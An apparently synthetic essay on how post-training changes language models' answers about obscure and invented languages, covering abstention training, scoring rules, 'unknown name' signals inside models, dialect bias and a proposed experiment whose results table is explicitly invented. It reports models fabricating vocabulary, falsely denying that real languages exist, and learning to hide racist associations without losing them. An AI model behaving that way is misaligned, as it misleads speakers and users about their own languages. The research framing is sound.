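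A test about languages needs two additions to the scoring rule. The scorer should count "There is no such language" as an error when the language is real. If denials counted as abstentions, a model could deny every unfamiliar language without penalty. On items that Grambank codes "?", a model should earn the full point for replying that published grammars don't settle the question, but still earn zero for "I don't know".

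OpenAI's published guidance for its models doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. According to Kalai and colleagues, as of April 2026 it ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty greater than zero. A model that answers at 10% confidence and one that answers only at 95% or above could both follow this guidance, though a teacher preparing a Cree worksheet would want the second.

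### Training models to abstain

Developers can include abstentions in the example replies used to train a model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google did this for Gemma 2 and reported better scores for factual accuracy, and that the developers of Llama 3.1 also documented such training. The examples have to match what the model knows. Training it to say "I don't know" about a fact it has learned teaches it to withhold knowledge, while training it to give a correct answer it never learned may teach it to make up answers. Developers therefore have to question the model first and write abstentions for the questions it gets wrong.

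A program could check thousands of a model's answers about grammatical features against the databases WALS and Grambank, so it would take little work to build training examples that teach the model when to abstain on low-resource languages. Nobody has reported doing this. Without such examples, a model has to apply what it learned about abstaining on common subjects, such as athletes and films, to a language like Dahalo.

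Other parts of post-training can work against these examples. *PhantomBench* cites research showing that models trained to be helpful often answer questions that have no answer. It also cites AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions on which training models to reason made them abstain less. This may be partly because reasoning training often rewards a correct final answer but not an honest abstention.

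*PhantomBench* tested only post-trained models, so its comparisons don't isolate the effect of post-training. Its results do suggest that post-training doesn't affect all models the same way. Gemma 2 9B treated 28% of invented terms as real when asked what they meant, compared with 87% for the later Gemma 3 12B. The two models differ in size and pretraining, so their post-training may account for only part of the gap.

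Reasoning can also make models underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through school mathematics problems before answering, the models' most common answer to a problem across 50 attempts was nearly always right, but their answers varied enough to make it look doubtful.

Reinforcement learning can reward stated uncertainty directly, an aim that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) pursues by training models to reason about their uncertainty. One suitable reward combines correctness with the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

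reward = y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model gains by giving the answer most likely to be right, and also by stating its true chance.

This removes the advantage of bluffing, but the trainer still needs to know which answers are right. The databases can supply the right answers about word order, but only a speaker can supply them for most Seke words.

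### When an obscure name looks like a fake one

Training a model to doubt unfamiliar names should reduce fabrication, but it may also make the model deny that real languages exist. Ferrando and colleagues' work on how models recognise names helps explain why.

They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs listed in Wikidata, a public database. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to look for signals that were active for one group and not the other. For each signal, they calculated

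separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find signals for unknown names. The best signals were in the model's middle layers and worked across all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Another was active for Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

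The signals influence whether an assistant abstains. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smallest Gemma 2 assistant, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. It declined far less often when they removed the signal's effect. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. A larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

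The researchers had found these signals with programs trained on the pretrained model. This suggests that the model could already notice an unfamiliar name before post-training, and that post-training connected this signal to declining to answer.

However, the signal doesn't separate real names from invented ones. The researchers found it using "unknown" names from Wikidata, most of which belonged to real things the model could recall nothing about. The signal was also more active for 283 real songs released after the model's training data ended. It tracks whether the model can recall facts about a name, so an obscure language and a fake one look alike by that measure.

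*PhantomBench* found a similar overlap in models' replies. It sorted abstentions into five kinds and compared the mixes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The mixes for invented and rare real concepts typically differed by 0.09, while both differed from the mix for common concepts by more than 0.4.

Nobody has looked for these "known" and "unknown" signals with language names, but if they work the same way, they could produce opposite errors. Dahalo might activate the "unknown" signal, and an assistant trained to be suspicious might then deny that the language exists. Plains Cree, a more familiar name, might activate the "known" signal and lead the assistant to invent vocabulary. Models might accept names from popular fiction more readily than either. Dies and colleagues found that invented statements about familiar fictional things generally disturbed models' judgements less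 than statements about unfamiliar made-up ones.

A model that recalls nothing about a name usually has no grounds for claiming that the language is real or that it isn't, and the example replies used in post-training could reflect this. "I don't recognise that name, but it may be a language I have no information about" is accurate whether the name is real or invented, while "No such language exists" is accurate only if it is invented. Developers could test the effect of the wording by training two copies of a model, one on each reply, and comparing how often they deny the existence of real languages that appear in neither set of examples.

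### Politer statements, unchanged associations

Feedback can also change how a model talks about a group without changing the associations it learned in pretraining. The main evidence is a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues on African American English. They gave models sentences with the same meaning in that variety and in Standard American English, then measured the probability of adjectives describing the speaker. The adjectives were relatively favourable when the prompt named African Americans, but strongly negative when only the dialect signalled the speaker's identity. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback widened this gap, because it taught models to hide open racism but left the associations in place.

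Abdullah and Orji used the same method with 260 sentences, each in four varieties: Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open models to judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. For each adjective, they calculated

q = score after the dialect sentence − score after the Standard American sentence

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for length. A positive q for "risky" means that the dialect made the word more likely. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English when the models judged tenants, but its advantage disappeared as the relationship became closer. Nationality therefore can't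 be the only cause, since both Nigerian varieties share it and only one has official prestige.

A language model wrote the Nigerian Pidgin sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the results may partly reflect how that model writes Pidgin. The ten models tested included both pretrained models and assistants, but the study did not compare any one model before and after training on feedback.

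The ratings may favour standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work on reward models, which learn to imitate raters' choices. These models often preferred standard English to African American English, and were about 4% less accurate on African American English texts.

Bui and colleagues' results for German dialects showed the opposite pattern, with more bias when the prompt named the dialect. This may be because developers and raters pay close attention to statements about race in the United States and very little to statements about speakers of Low German. If so, feedback may not have softened even the explicit descriptions of most small languages. Where it has, a test based only on those descriptions will miss the underlying bias. A tester with access to an open model can measure the probability of adjectives such as "primitive" and "rich" after a language's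 name, and again after a passage written in that language.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would put the same questions about languages to a pretrained model, a version of it fine-tuned on examples, and a version tuned with rewards. The three versions of Mistral 7B that Nakkiran and colleagues compared would be enough for a first attempt.

The questions should cover well-known languages, little-documented languages and invented names with similar letter patterns. For each name, the tester would ask whether the language exists, which family it belongs to, and what its word for "water" is. Multiple-choice questions from Grambank, with "unknown" as an option, would show whether post-training changed the model's knowledge or only its willingness to answer.

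Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so every prompt needs a few worked examples. Nakkiran and colleagues used five. A model is more likely to abstain if the examples include two answers of "I don't know" than if all five are confident answers. The tester should try both sets of examples on all three versions of the model, and also test the two tuned versions in their normal chat format.

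The scorer should then count each kind of reply separately. These invented results from asking for the word for "water" in 200 little-documented languages show why.

| | Pretrained | Example-tuned | Reward-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Fabricated word | 150 | 160 | 110 |
| Denial that the language exists | 10 | 6 | 45 |
| Abstention | 20 | 12 | 24 |

After reward tuning, fabrications fell from 160 to 110, while denials rose by 39 and abstentions by only 12. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model telling people that their language isn't real, which a scorer who counted only fabrications would miss. Since every version answers the same questions, the tester can also trace which languages moved from one category of answer to another.

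Testing only the Mistral 7B family would show the effect of one training recipe, and Mistral 7B is now old and small. A second run could use OLMo, whose original 7B model was trained on the searchable Dolma dataset. The tester could count how often each language's name appears in Dolma and check whether denials are most common for the rarest names and fabrications for more familiar ones.

Researchers could isolate the effect of raters who can't check the answers by training two copies of the same example-tuned model, one on ratings from people who don't know the languages in question and the other on ratings from speakers and linguists. Both groups would rate the same pairs of replies, and the test would use different languages from the training. If the first copy fabricated more, the cause would be its raters' inability to check the answers.
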